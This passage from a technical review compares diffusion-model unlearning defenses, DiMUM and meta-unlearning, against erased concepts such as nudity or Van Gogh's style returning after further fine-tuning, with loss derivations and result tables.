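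### DiMUM: teaching the model a replacement

Yuan and colleagues attribute the return of erased concepts to erasing losses that never converge. SalUn's loss, for example, has no sensible target at low noise levels. The retain loss also keeps the weights near their original values. Training therefore stops at a point that isn't a minimum of the ordinary loss, and further training can move the weights back towards those values.

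Their alternative, DiMUM (Diffusion Model Unlearning by Memorization), pairs prompts for the erased concept with images from the retain set and trains on these pairs in the ordinary way. Let $\mathcal{D}'$ be the set of mismatched pairs. The objective is

$$L(\theta)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\in\mathcal{D}'}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\in\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

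In the "misaligned image" version of SalUn, which Fan and colleagues describe in their prose, the model receives noisy images of birds with the prompt "automobile" and learns to predict the added noise. This target is meaningful at every noise level, and the model learns a definite output for the old prompt.

If the model reaches a minimum of the retain loss, more training on similar images produces almost no gradient, so it has no reason to move. The argument needs the two terms to be compatible. At a minimum of their sum,

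$$\nabla L_r=-\beta\,\nabla L_{\mathcal{D}'}$$

where $L_r$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ are the two expectations. The gradient on the retain set is zero only if the mismatched pairs have a zero gradient too. A large network can probably come close to this, since the two terms use different prompts.

On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues erased five classes one at a time, then trained each model for up to 60,000 more steps without the erased class. The table gives the highest share of images that showed the erased class at any point, averaged over the five classes.

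| Method | Steps spent erasing | Further training on the retain set | Further training on unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 10,000 | 80% | 52% |
| | 20,000 | 51% | 33% |
| DiMUM | 10,000 | 52% | 30% |
| | 20,000 | 14% | 8% |

DiMUM resisted the return of erased classes better than SalUn in every comparison, and its images of the other classes had a lower FID whichever of the five classes was erased. Some classes returned much more easily than others. After 20,000 steps of SalUn and further training on the retain set, cats reached 81% and airplanes 19%. With 40,000 steps of DiMUM, birds, cats and deer all stayed below 6%.

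Further training on the retain set restored more of the erased concepts than training on unseen images did, even though the models had just trained on the retain set. This is consistent with the models returning to an old minimum, because the original model had trained on those same images for a million steps. However, the unseen set was much smaller, which could also have limited how much returned.

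In the Van Gogh test, further training brought the style back in 17% of DiMUM's images after 1,000 steps of erasing and in 2% after 2,000 steps, well below the rates for SalUn and Scissorhands. But the further training deliberately excluded Van Gogh's style. The test therefore doesn't fully support the word "irreversible" in the paper's title, since someone might train the model on his paintings.

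DiMUM updates all the weights, while SalUn freezes half of them. DiMUM's advantage over SalUn could come from its new loss or from updating the weights that SalUn freezes. The experiments don't separate these two explanations, but running DiMUM with SalUn's mask would.

### Meta-unlearning: preparing for later training

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case, in which the new images show the erased concept itself. It simulates training on such images in advance and adjusts the model to learn poorly from them. It adds this objective to an existing erasing method.

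Write $L_f$ and $L_r$ for the ordinary training losses on forget and retain images, and $g_f$ and $g_r$ for their gradients. One simulated step of relearning moves the weights to $\theta'=\theta-\tau g_f$. Meta-unlearning then minimizes

$$L_{\text{meta}}=-L_f(\theta')-\zeta\left[L_r(\theta')-L_r(\theta)\right]$$

The first term rewards a high error on the forget set after the step. The second, weighted by $\zeta$, rewards damage to retained content. For a small step, $L_f$ falls by about $\tau\lVert g_f\rVert^2$ and $L_r$ changes by about $-\tau g_f^{T}g_r$, which gives

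$$L_{\text{meta}}\approx-L_f(\theta)+\tau\lVert g_f\rVert_2^2+\tau\zeta\,g_f^{T}g_r$$

Minimizing the middle term makes the gradient on the forget set small, so relearning starts slowly. Minimizing the last term makes the forget-set gradient $g_f$ and the retain-set gradient $g_r$ oppose each other. If $g_f=(1,0)$ and $g_r=(-0.5,1)$, their inner product is −0.5, and a step that lowers the loss on nude images by $\tau$ raises the loss on retained images by $0.5\tau$. Scissorhands uses the same inner product to stop repair from restoring the concept, while meta-unlearning changes the model so that restoring the concept damages what it retained, an effect Gao, Pang and colleagues call self-destruction.

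One test of whether erased concepts return used nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, erased with ESD, UCE and two other methods, none of which uses saliency masks. RECE, one of the other two, repeats UCE's edit on new text vectors that still bring the concept back. The table gives the share of images generated from I2P prompts that contain nudity, before and after further training on nude or harmless images.

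| Method | Version | Before | Nude images, 50 steps | Nude images, 300 steps | Harmless images, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD on all U-Net weights | ordinary | 6.3% | 47.9% | 59.9% | 14.8% |
| | meta | 0% | 5.6% | 35.9% | 5.6% |
| UCE | ordinary | 16.9% | 28.2% | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| | meta | 1.4% | 18.3% | 43.0% | 4.2% |
| RECE | ordinary | 4.9% | 11.3% | 22.5% | 7.8% |
| | meta | 4.2% | 5.6% | 15.5% | 5.6% |

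The scores are multiples of about 0.7%, which suggests 142 images per test, so differences of a few points may be noise. The larger differences show that meta-unlearning slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. It worked very well for ESD after 50 steps, but after 300 steps more than a third of the images contained nudity.

In the ordinary models, further training on nude images also restored far more of the erased content than the same number of steps on harmless images. UCE's erasure had seemed almost unaffected by training on images of other celebrities, but it lost much of its effect after training on images of nudity, which UCE had erased less well from the start.

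Meta-unlearning does little harm to image quality before any further training. COCO FID rose by at most 1.6 points and fell for some methods. Meta-unlearning gave almost no added protection against adversarial prompts, whose attack success rate on RECE was 62.7% with it and 64.8% without it.

The self-destruction is harder to assess. After one step of training on nude images, a meta-unlearned version of UCE generated no recognizable person when prompted with "woman". By twelve steps it could generate women again, though not very well. Since further training repairs some of the damage, the self-destruction may delay misuse more than deter it.

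These papers report no tests of either defense with a saliency mask. A mask would be easy to add, but it could weaken the defense. Meta-unlearning is meant to shrink the gradient of later training across all the weights, but with a mask it could adjust only some of them, while someone who trains the model later could adjust any of them.
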